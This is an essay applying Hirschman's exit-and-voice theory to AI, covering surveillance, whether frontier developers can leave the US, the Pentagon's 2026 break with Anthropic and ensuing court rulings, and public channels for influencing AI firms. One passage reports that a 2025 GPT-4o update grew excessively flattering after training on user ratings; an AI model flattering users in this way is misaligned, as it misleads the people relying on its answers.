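Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth. It found large oil reserves in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and put much of the revenue into a public fund. This suggests that a state's institutions when the money arrives matter more than the money itself. That is encouraging for established democracies, but much less so for other states. However, oil can't do the work of police officers or clerks, so Norway still needed them, as well as taxpayers. AI might replace all of these people, and no existing oil state shows what would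 happen then.

Most countries don't have a leading AI developer to tax. Carvalho expects them to lose income tax as jobs disappear, while the companies that replaced the workers book their profits in tax havens. Such a state would be short of money and might depend on a foreign company, rather than becoming independent of its citizens in the way an oil state does.

### Where the argument is weakest

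States still depend heavily on people who work. According to the US Treasury, income and payroll taxes on individuals supplied about 84 per cent of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, and corporate income tax about 11 per cent. American unemployment stayed between 4 and 5 per cent throughout 2025. Those figures predate the best models of 2026, so they can't rule out a change that has just begun. But even OpenAI's agents can't yet replace its researchers, and agents that could do so might still be unable to do physical jobs such as driving a bus or guarding a prison.

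Dependence on wage taxes also means that sudden mass unemployment would hurt the government sooner than its critics. Officials would have to find new revenue quickly, and they would still need the public's cooperation while they did. Citizens who want guarantees therefore have more bargaining power now than they would after the new revenue arrived.

Taxes would not necessarily disappear either. Carvalho's family avoids taxes on sales and wages, but it still owns a factory and land, and a state can tax property every year whether or not anyone sells anything. Valuing a robot factory that never sells a robot would be difficult, though tax authorities already value houses that nobody has sold for decades. A powerful owner might refuse to pay, so the state's ability to collect the tax would depend on who controls the police.

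States can also give people a share of the income directly. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, which left each resident with $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could vote the governor out, and the dividend survived. People who received such a payment but could not vote would keep it only as long as their rulers chose.

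Pensioners are a useful test of Carvalho's central claim that elites look after only the people they need. Most pensioners neither work nor fight. East Germany, which didn't have to win their votes, willingly let them leave. Democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers and partly because younger people have parents and expect to grow old. So people can keep their influence after their labour stops being useful. But democracies still need workers and soldiers, who help protect the elections that pensioners rely on. Nobody knows whether elections would be as secure in a country where almost nobody was needed to work or fight.

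### Surveillance and the cost of speaking

A state that still needs its citizens can weaken them by making protest more dangerous, which raises the cost of voice (c). Crowds protect their members by making them hard to identify. If 10,000 people march and the police can identify 50, each marcher has a one in 200 chance of being identified. If cameras identify 8,000, the chance is four in five, and the state can then punish those people with little effort by blocking a promotion or a train ticket.

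The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 86,000 full-time employees, about one for every 190 people, as well as a large network of paid informants. It was still bad at finding people who disliked the regime but kept quiet about it. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* argues that exit visas helped the government identify these people, because anyone who applied for one revealed their opinion. An AI system that could read everyone's messages would identify them without waiting for them to apply. It would also need far fewer employees, so the state would depend less on people who could change sides.

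The best-known evidence that AI surveillance works comes from China. According to Carvalho, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found in 2023 that local governments there bought facial-recognition technology after civil unrest, and that the purchases then helped reduce unrest. The four researchers also found that China was exporting the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

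The data on unrest predate the largest recent test of whether surveillance prevents protest. In November 2022 people in Shanghai, Beijing and other Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Cameras did not prevent the crowds from forming, although police later traced and detained some participants. Within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, partly because of the protests and partly because the virus was already spreading and the restrictions were damaging the economy. Surveillance may work better against protests over local grievances, which depend on a few organizers, than against anger that millions of people feel at once.

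Repression can also produce more protest. *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* (Steinert and Dworschak 2022) compares East German localities between 1984 and 1989, using local surveillance records to account for the possibility that some places had more prisoners because they had more dissent. Political imprisonment still made protest in 1989 more likely, and Steinert and Dworschak argue that it helped the opposition organize. Gehlbach's model, in which leaders always gain by making it harder to organize, leaves out this effect.

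AI might let a government avoid that mistake. Imprisoning a dissident angers relatives and may create a symbol, but if the state silently blocks a dissident's messages to other dissidents, the sender may not know that it has acted. Nobody has measured how well such methods work over many years, and the East German evidence comes from a regime that had only cruder ones.

### Who can emigrate, and what they can't escape

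Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. Many governments know this, and about 79 per cent of autocracies restrict foreign travel to some degree, compared with 4 per cent of democracies. By one estimate, 30 to 45 per cent of autocracies require some citizens to get an exit visa.

Few of today's emigrants have the advantages that East Germans had. They usually need a visa, savings and a skill that another country wants, so an engineer can leave more easily than a cleaner. Automation could remove the engineer's advantage, because foreign governments would have less reason to issue visas for work that AI can do. The home government would also have less reason to mind engineers leaving, so exit value (E) and dependence (L) would fall together.

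A country that competes for AI researchers is a partial exception. A government that wants a leading AI industry would struggle to build one if it lost a few hundred people who know how, so it may treat them very well. That protects everyone else only if these researchers care how the government treats other people and are willing to leave over it.

Emigration protects people best from harms that stop at the border, such as a bad tax or a brutal police force. If a government is careless with military AI, people who leave can still be harmed by a cyberattack that spreads to hospitals abroad or by an engineered disease. Carvalho expects AI to help states develop new weapons of mass destruction, some of which could harm people in any country. Leaving can also make the danger slightly worse, because the government loses a critic and often a voter. Citizens who fear these harms usually have more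 to gain by staying to oppose them, as long as they can do so without going to prison.

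## Whether AI companies and governments can leave each other

Few citizens can move to another country when their government treats them badly, but owners of wealth have often been able to move their money. The idea that this restrains rulers dates to the 18th century, according to Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). Wealth once consisted mostly of land and buildings, which a king could easily find and tax. Trade created more mobile forms, such as ships, company shares and bills of exchange, which let a merchant send wealth abroad without a trace. Montesquieu thought rulers would have to govern more wisely because sudden seizures would no longer work. Adam Smith wrote that the owner of capital is "properly a citizen of the world" and will leave a country that taxes it too harshly.

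Hirschman was less enthusiastic about capital flight in his own time. Rich people often moved their money abroad when a government planned to tax them more or help the poor, so the threat of exit could stop reforms as well as abuses. He expected the threat to work worst against the largest and most powerful countries, whose capitalists feel they have nowhere else to go. They would use voice instead, trying to influence public opinion and policy. The leading AI developers are in such a country, and OpenAI's president has helped set up a large political fund there.

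### What a developer would have to move

Some of an AI developer's assets are hard to move, like land, and others move as easily as a bill of exchange. Its chips fill enormous buildings, but a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are a file that can be sent across a border in hours, though the file is of little use without chips to run it.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers a company that wants to escape the American government's power entirely, perhaps because the government has become hostile to it or has passed strict safety rules. The company would need to take its chips, staff, money and model weights with it.

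Chips are the hardest to move. The US controls their export, and a company that sends its own chips abroad is exporting them even if it doesn't sell them. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time. At 5,000 per shipment, a developer with two million chips would need 400 undetected shipments. Buying new chips abroad would also be difficult, because the manufacturers use American equipment and software, which lets the US government press them to refuse.

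The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block a departing company's foreign payments. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A company moving to Canada would need such transactions to pay Canadian landlords, suppliers and banks. Almost every large international bank wants to do business in the United States, so it would hesitate to help the company get around the restrictions. The president could use this law or tighten export controls without asking Congress, and people who broke the rules could go to prison.

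Redwood Research thinks the same powers cover model weights. A company might secretly copy its weights abroad, but people would suspect it when a very capable model appeared there without a long training run. The staff could leave most easily, probably with their savings, but they could not compete, using only what they remember, with the companies that still had the chips, money and weights.

### How strong the barriers are

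Readers of the analysis objected that the US government may be more relaxed about a developer leaving than Redwood Research assumes, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China and American companies to build data centres in the Middle East. Redwood Research replies that chip sales earn profits for American companies and make other countries rely on American technology, while a developer's departure would do neither. The government can also stop the chip sales later, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

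Another reader doubted that export controls cover weights. The emergency powers law has an exception for "informational materials", and a judge relied partly on it in 2020 to block an order against the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that weights are information and so fall under the exception, though it excludes some items that export controls already cover. The block on foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests that the government would act before hearing the developer's argument.

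A company could also put its headquarters in Europe and keep renting American data centres. This would be much easier, but the US government could still cut off its access to them. Over several years, where companies install new chips will matter more than where today's chips are. A developer might therefore expand abroad instead of at home, without announcing a move. Redwood Research expects a backlash against this too, but a government would find it harder to tell when to intervene.

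Outside China and perhaps the European Union, any country rich enough to host a frontier developer depends heavily on one of the large powers. A company that moved from the United States to Canada, for example, might not escape American pressure.

No frontier developer has tried to leave, so the argument is untested. It is convincing about a sudden departure but less so about a slow one. A developer can probably threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere, which might win it a tax concession, but it cannot credibly threaten to move everything. Leaving is therefore not a way to escape either safety regulation or a government that abuses its power.

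Hirschman described two ways for a state to respond when people leave. In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 15 people per thousand each year, mostly to Britain, and adopted an economic plan to give people reasons to stay. East Germany built a wall to keep people in. The US government could respond to a dissatisfied AI developer in either way, but blocking the company from leaving would be quicker than offering it better terms.

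### Threatening to move and threatening to withdraw

A company can leave a market by withdrawing its product, without moving its headquarters. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, replied that the rules were not up for negotiation. Two days after the threat, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed after the Act became law in 2024 with duties for developers of general-purpose models.

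OpenAI still got part of what it wanted. It had lobbied officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk in every use, and the final law does not treat them that way. The lobbying began before Altman's remark, and other companies and some governments wanted the same thing, so the threat probably added little.

Regulators can often work out whether a developer's threat to leave is credible. If the developer makes $3 billion a year in Europe and new rules would cost it $500 million a year, it would be $2.5 billion a year worse off leaving than complying. The threat is credible only if the rules would cost more than the European business is worth, or if obeying them in Europe would force changes everywhere else.

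In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. The regulator won these changes even though millions of Italians could have blamed it for the loss of a popular product.

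Harm can still cross borders after a developer withdraws from a country, just as it can after a person emigrates. If a developer stopped selling in Europe to avoid a testing rule, it could still train the same model in California, and European regulators would have less power over it than before.

A company can leave an American state more easily than it can leave the United States, because the federal barriers to leaving the country don't stop a move from California to Texas. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as state officials examined the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no such plans. The next month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let the restructuring proceed and listed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among the concessions he had won. A threat to leave has force when officials want to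 keep the company, as Bonta evidently did.

### How the Pentagon broke with Anthropic

Governments are also customers of AI companies, and when dissatisfied, they have options that other customers lack. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

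That autumn the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

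On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave the company until five o'clock that Friday to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, using powers that Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

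Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. On Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian projects. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

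Most dissatisfied customers can only take their own business elsewhere, but the government also tried to get other customers to leave Anthropic. Ending the July agreement alone would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. The company feared that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least 20 times as much. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

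### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

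The government had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory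 Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". A developer could manipulate a model's design before delivery, so the court's concern did not depend on a remote off-switch.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. They do not let the government enforce Trump's wider ban or forbid contractors from using Claude in their civilian business. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

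The two courts disagree about what the government was punishing. Lin thought it was Anthropic's voice, since officials had tolerated the same restrictions for two years and called the company a risk only after the argument became public. The appeals court thought it was the refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. On that view, a company that said nothing in public could still face a designation for refusing. Anthropic made a similar point when it asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

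*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product. Anthropic did hope to keep selling on its own conditions, but it also offered to help the Pentagon leave.

At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that a government that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is a good argument against the ban on contractors' civilian business with Anthropic. It is weaker against the ban on Claude in defence work, because if the Pentagon only stopped buying Claude directly, it might still receive it inside other companies' products.

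### Whether OpenAI's deal weakened Anthropic's refusal

A customer loses less by leaving when it has another supplier. Suppose the Pentagon values Claude without restrictions at 100, Claude with the two restrictions at 90, and the best unrestricted rival at 80. The Pentagon should accept the restrictions, but switch if the rival improves to 95. Anthropic can insist on its conditions only while its lead over its rivals is worth more to the Pentagon than the uses it refuses to allow.

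Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests that he thought the lead was too small. OpenAI was also more accommodating about military decisions. Techdirt quotes a transcript in which Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were right.

But the Pentagon was still interested in Claude. On 4 March, after the OpenAI deal and the formal designation, the official negotiating with Amodei sent new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. The government was evidently willing to return when Anthropic had something it particularly wanted.

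OpenAI's deal therefore probably made it easier for the Pentagon to leave Anthropic, though Claude still had value to it. Hegseth had begun demanding in January that all AI suppliers allow unrestricted lawful use, and he threatened Anthropic before OpenAI's deal was public. He might have carried out the threat even without that deal, to warn other suppliers.

Anthropic's refusal lost it the customer but also led to a change in OpenAI's contract. The refusal drew attention to domestic surveillance, and after customers and staff objected, OpenAI added stricter limits on such surveillance. These limits provided some of the protection Anthropic had asked for. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

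If every developer had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the restrictions, run an open-weight model itself or force a company to supply it. Each developer would have been tempted to take the contract, and a formal agreement among competitors to refuse might have broken antitrust law. A united refusal would also have given the Pentagon more reason to use the Defense Production Act. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a state that depends on a citizen with a good alternative has to give in, but a real state may be able to take the alternative away. A company that makes itself indispensable may therefore lose the freedom to refuse.

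### What independence costs a foreign government

Most countries have no frontier AI developer. Their governments can rent American models, run open-weight models (mostly Chinese), or fund their own. In February 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund of public and private money for "AI gigafactories". It plans to build up to five of these data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

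Sharing the cost makes the gigafactories affordable. €20 billion is about €44 for each of 450 million Europeans, whereas a country of five million people would have to spend €4,000 per person. The sum is still small compared with what the leading companies spend. Anthropic's November share sale alone raised more than three times as much. Amazon said in late 2025 that it had installed nearly 500,000 of its own chips in a single project that Anthropic uses. All five gigafactories together would contain about as many chips, though Amazon's are less powerful than Nvidia's best.

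Europe would also need a model to run in its data centres. It could train one, which requires researchers and data, or use an open-weight model that somebody else has published. The best chips are American designs, so the US government could refuse to license more of them. It could not easily stop Europe from using the chips already installed, so a cut-off would weaken the alternative gradually, over several years.

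Even an inferior alternative can improve a government's bargaining position. Suppose a health service pays €300 million a year for a foreign model that does work worth €1 billion. A domestic system could provide 60 per cent of that value and would cost €100 million a year to run, for a net benefit of €500 million. If the foreign developer raises its price to €600 million, the net benefit of staying falls to €400 million, so the health service can credibly threaten to leave. Without the domestic system, it would pay the higher price.

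The domestic system also reduces the harm the developer could do by cutting off access. At the original price, the health service would lose €200 million a year if the foreign model disappeared, compared with €700 million if it had no substitute. But if the foreign model's work becomes worth €2 billion and the domestic system does not improve, the developer can charge up to €1.5 billion before the health service would be better off leaving. The domestic system may give a government no bargaining power for tasks that only the newest models can do.

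Governments can also bargain together without building anything. If 27 governments each spend €100 million a year with one developer, each can threaten to withdraw only that amount, but together they can threaten to withdraw €2.7 billion. Pooled purchasing increases the developer's dependence on its customers (L), while a pooled computing programme increases the customers' exit value (E). Europe would benefit from both, because a developer can ignore even a large customer that has no alternative.

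Neither helps much if the US government orders the developer to stop. Europe would then have to bargain with Washington, and it has some other leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines. But they contain American parts, which the US could withhold in retaliation.

### Who can leave whom

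| Who leaves whom | Cost of leaving | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer moves out of the United States | Most of its chips, funding and probably its lead | The president, through export controls and emergency powers |
| A developer moves to another American state | Relocation, and staff who will not move | Hardly anyone, unless the company has promised to stay |
| A developer withdraws its product from a foreign market | The profit it made there, and customers who go to rivals | Hardly anyone, apart from customers with contracts |
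| A developer refuses to sell to its own government | The contract, and possibly much more if the government retaliates | The government, if it can compel supply; courts can limit this |
| The US government drops a developer | The work of replacing the model, and perhaps a weaker substitute | Courts can limit the punishment, but rarely the choice of supplier |
| A foreign government drops American models | Billions for its own capacity, or reliance on models from China | The US can restrict new chips, but not easily the ones already installed |

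## Making voice count when nobody can leave

Companies and governments can at least try to leave each other, but a person whose disability claim an AI system rejects can't take it to a rival welfare agency. Other people could leave but would gain nothing, because every employer in their trade uses similar software or because the harm would follow them abroad. Clark, Golder and Golder's game implies that voice, the only option these people have, is worthless to them, since the state ignores complaints from anyone who will stay regardless. But Hirschman thought that people who can't leave sometimes have more influence.

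### Why a monopoly may welcome some competition

Hirschman worried less about monopolies that charge too much, the usual concern of economists, than about lazy ones. Competition is the obvious cure for high prices, but a little of it can make life easier for a lazy monopoly by taking away the customers who complain most. He had in mind Latin American power companies whose service was so poor that their most demanding customers installed their own generators. Rulers in the region similarly encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and Hirschman joked that the right of asylum there was almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

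Suppose one company sells the only AI system good enough to read hospital scans, and the system starts to miss tumours. If the large university hospitals can afford to build a replacement, they will, and the small hospitals will still depend on a supplier that has lost its best-informed critics. If no hospital can leave, the specialists who can prove the fault have to keep arguing with the supplier. But this helps only if the supplier's managers would rather fix the fault than keep hearing complaints. Managers who profit from the fault, or never have to meet the people complaining, can leave it unfixed.

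Hirschman also denied that people with nowhere else to go are powerless in politics. Conservatives won the 1964 Republican nomination for Barry Goldwater, much as activists helped George McGovern win the Democratic nomination in 1972. Both candidates lost by a landslide, which suggests that captive members can pull an organization far from what everyone else wants. The activists could act on their anger because party rules let delegates choose the nominee, whereas the hospitals have no vote on how their supplier runs its business.

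### Why a half-open exit may be the worst

*Taking Voice Seriously* (2022) defends Hirschman against the formal models. It argues that people have influence when leaving is either easy or almost impossible, and have the least influence in between.

*Taking Voice Seriously* agrees with Clark, Golder and Golder about what happens when leaving is easy. Its argument about cases where leaving is hard depends on how people come to act together. Gehlbach's model and Clark, Golder and Golder's both treat this as a problem that members have already solved or can solve with a fixed amount of effort. *Taking Voice Seriously* objects that this leaves out the central part of politics. It draws on the political scientist Luis Medina, who studies protests that people join only if they expect enough others to join too. The resignations from journal boards were protests of this kind.

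A sudden harm that affects everyone can change those expectations. Medina imagines a dictator considering a fivefold increase in the price of water. People can't stop drinking water or buy it more cheaply elsewhere, so they all know that their neighbours face the same problem. Personal ties can also change expectations, because people who have lived or worked together for years can ask each other to come to a meeting. These ties are weaker where people don't stay long.

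Letting only some people leave could be worse than letting nobody leave. Suppose ten parents are unhappy with a school. The first is willing to protest alone, the second will join if one person is already protesting, the third if two are, and so on. If nobody can leave, all ten end up protesting. Now suppose the second parent, and only that parent, can afford a private school. The second parent leaves, so the third never sees two people protesting, and the first protests alone. The school has lost one family in ten and received one complaint, so it has little reason to change. If all ten could afford to leave, it would have to improve or close.

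In his 1970 book, Hirschman expected discontented people to use voice if they did not exit, so his account does not have this weak middle. The weak middle appears once people can also stay and say nothing.

Firms that need the most capable AI models are in this middle position, since they can choose from two or three developers, and switching is expensive but possible. Gans and colleagues' work on airlines suggested that customers have the most voice in such a market. Both arguments can be right if they apply to different complaints. A developer can satisfy one large customer with a discount, so that customer doesn't need to organize with others. But no single customer is valuable enough to make a developer change which models it trains or releases, so customers who want that have to act together.

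Some evidence suggests that voice can inform rulers who would otherwise go too far. Governments have often faced protests after raising the price of petrol, which, like water, is hard to do without. Peasants who rebelled briefly sometimes won lower taxes, because the revolt showed rulers how well the peasants could organize. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) found that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to judge how much tax farmers could bear, for instance because soil quality varied. None of this evidence measures how organizations respond across the whole range of exit costs, and *Taking Voice Seriously* calls for experiments and observational studies that would.

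East Germany is hard to reconcile with the argument that people gain influence when they cannot leave. Its people hardly protested while the Wall shut them in, and protest in 1989 was most common in places that a moderate number had left. *Taking Voice Seriously* assumes that speaking up carries a modest, fixed burden, so its argument does not cover a country with the Stasi. Being shut in therefore gives people influence only where they can speak fairly safely.

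### When the organization needs nobody

The rulers in these examples need something from the people they take from. The dictator who raises the price of water fears being overthrown. A king who taxes farmers must leave them enough seed for next year's crop, or he will have nothing to tax. An elected government needs votes. *Taking Voice Seriously* accepts that if the ruler already knows everything and gains only what the people lose, an organized group still has to threaten something, such as rebelling or voting against the ruler at the next election.

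Being unable to leave can therefore help people organize, but it doesn't give the ruler a reason to care. Suppose Medina's dictator lives on taxes from AI companies and relies on autonomous weapons for protection. A fivefold rise in the price of water might still bring everyone into the streets. The dictator would learn that people were desperate, but would lose nothing by ignoring them. So the argument that captivity creates influence fails in the case Carvalho and others fear most, unless something other than needing the protesters makes the ruler respond.

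### Giving people a way out

Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, would rather give people a way to leave than rely on voice. He argues that democratic theorists have wrongly treated exit as something for markets. A right to leave is easy to use, and Warren thinks it most helps people who have no voice.

His concern is partly about scale. Anyone can speak at a town meeting, but being heard in a large country takes education, organization and time, so people who lack them tend to stay silent. Recent campaigns against data centres show the difference. Residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, needed only a few hundred signatures to force a vote on the financing of a local data centre, and submitted 425 for each of two measures, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Campaigners seeking to ban large data centres throughout Ohio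 needed 413,487 and missed the deadline, as Montminy (2026) reports in *Data Centers on the Ballot*.

Warren's model is the school voucher, which lets poor parents leave a bad school as rich parents already can. Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, extends the idea to laws, arguing that people in a federal system can pressure a state by moving out of it, and that this sometimes works better than deliberation.

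*Taking Voice Seriously* makes two objections to Warren. A hospital or school hardly notices when one person leaves, especially if someone else takes their place. And most families have only a few schools or hospitals within reach, so vouchers may give them enough exit to weaken voice but too little to create real competition.

Warren's idea could still help some people who deal with a public monopoly. For example, a welfare agency could let every claimant choose between an AI system and a human official. If 40 per cent of claimants with mental illnesses chose the official, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else, the agency would know where to look for a fault, and those claimants could avoid it in the meantime. But somebody would have to make the agency offer the choice and pay for the officials. The choice would also not help people whom an AI system harms without deciding a claim they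 made.

### When every employer uses similar software

Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, argues that exit and voice are both inadequate for workers whom AI systems hire and manage. Capasso starts from the neo-republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power over them, even if that power is never used, as when a slave has a kind master.

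On this view, a worker who resigns escapes one employer but not the norms all employers share. Job applicants with non-Western names have admitted changing them to look more Western because they feared screening software would discriminate against them. An applicant who does this neither leaves nor complains, and may never find out whether the software would have rejected them under their original name. Capasso is also sceptical of a universal basic income, which would make quitting easier but would not change how employers use their power over whoever does the work.

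Capasso's alternative is workplace democracy, in which workers have equal power in making the rules they work under. Workers would have a say over AI systems before an employer installs them, and the right to bargain or sue afterwards.

Some of this argument is closer to Hirschman's than Capasso suggests. Hirschman had already described competitors that are all equally bad, and a worker's vote on the rules is a form of voice. Capasso's more original point is that it may be unclear who is responsible for a harm. An employer can blame the software company, which can blame the data, which reflect what thousands of other employers did in the past. A rejected applicant may not know whom to complain to.

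Workplace democracy would also leave out people who have no workplace to vote in, such as the rejected applicant. And workers may not use their power to protect outsiders. OpenAI's staff used their considerable power in November 2023 to bring back a chief executive whom a safety board had dismissed.

### Which channels bind anyone

*Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020), a study of online communities, divides voice into two kinds. Effective voice, such as a vote, "brings about a binding effect according to transparent processes". Affective voice, such as a debate, tries to move or persuade, and whoever is in charge can ignore it. The same distinction can be used to assess the channels open to people who want to influence an AI company or a government that uses AI.

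| Channel | Who decides what happens next | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback form or button | The company | Affective |
| Public consultation | The company, unless it commits itself in advance | Mostly affective |
| Open letter | The person or company that receives it | Affective, but stronger if the signatories can leave |
| Protest | The company or government it targets | Affective |
| Lawsuit | A court | Effective, as far as the law and the remedy go |
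| Binding vote | The voters | Effective, within the territory that votes |

Affective voice can have large effects, but the people who use it don't control them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o partly on the basis of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days, and it later said that the ratings had probably contributed to the flattery. Frey and Schneider point out that people who press such buttons can't see how a platform combines the results.

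Consultations give people more room to explain themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. When it released its Claude 3 models the next year, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. The public did change the principles Anthropic used, but Anthropic alone chose how many of the public's principles to adopt and which.

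The clearest success for an open letter came in 2018, when Google employees signed one against Project Maven and the company later let the contract lapse. In March 2023, another open letter asked AI developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause. The Google employees' letter asked for much less, and the company needed its signers, who could resign.

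Protests against AI companies grew more frequent in 2026. In July, hundreds of people marched to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*). In October, a nationwide protest called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to regulate (KQED 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). AI researchers were among the protesters at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading (Katsuyama 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). There is no public sign that any of the companies changed its plans in response. But a protest can also recruit people who later vote or sue, which is one reason Frey and Schneider consider the two kinds of voice complementary.

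A court can order a company to act, but the effect depends on what the court orders. In 2020 Italian trade unions sued the food-delivery company Deliveroo in Bologna over a system called Frank, which ranked riders by how reliably they turned up for shifts. Riders with lower scores could lose their priority for future work. Frank treated riders who cancelled late because they were ill or striking the same as riders who cancelled for trivial reasons. The court found this discriminatory and ordered Deliveroo to compensate the unions, but according to Capasso, the algorithm did not change.

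Voters have had the most success with data centres. McCauley counts 47 local measures on them that American voters decided in 2026, up to 13 November, and in 46 the voters chose to limit development. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and five others banned them altogether. Citizens' petitions put most such measures on the ballot, and the disputes also led to recall elections against local officials.

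Of the 50 measures that Montminy counted for the year, ten were advisory, so officials could ignore them. The bans bind developers only in the towns that passed them, and a company can build in the next town. Voters' main worries were water, electricity, land and noise, so the measures don't restrict what developers do with their models. A statewide ban would matter more to a developer but is much harder to win, as the failed petition in Ohio shows.

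Companies can give their users a binding vote too, but the companies write the rules. In 2009 Facebook let users vote on a change to its policies and promised to honour the result if 30 per cent of active users took part. That then meant 60 million people, and about 600,000 voted. In 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish such votes and held a vote on the proposal. About 88 per cent of the roughly 670,000 voters opposed it, but turnout was again far below 30 per cent, so Facebook went ahead.

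### What voice needs when exit is closed

Australia's "robodebt" scheme is a good test of voice without exit, because the people it harmed could not leave and the government had little need of them. From 2016 the government used an automated system to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The system used simple arithmetic rather than AI, spreading a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, the system would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and could calculate that the person had been overpaid. It produced false debts for more than 400,000 people. They eventually won, but it took more than three years.

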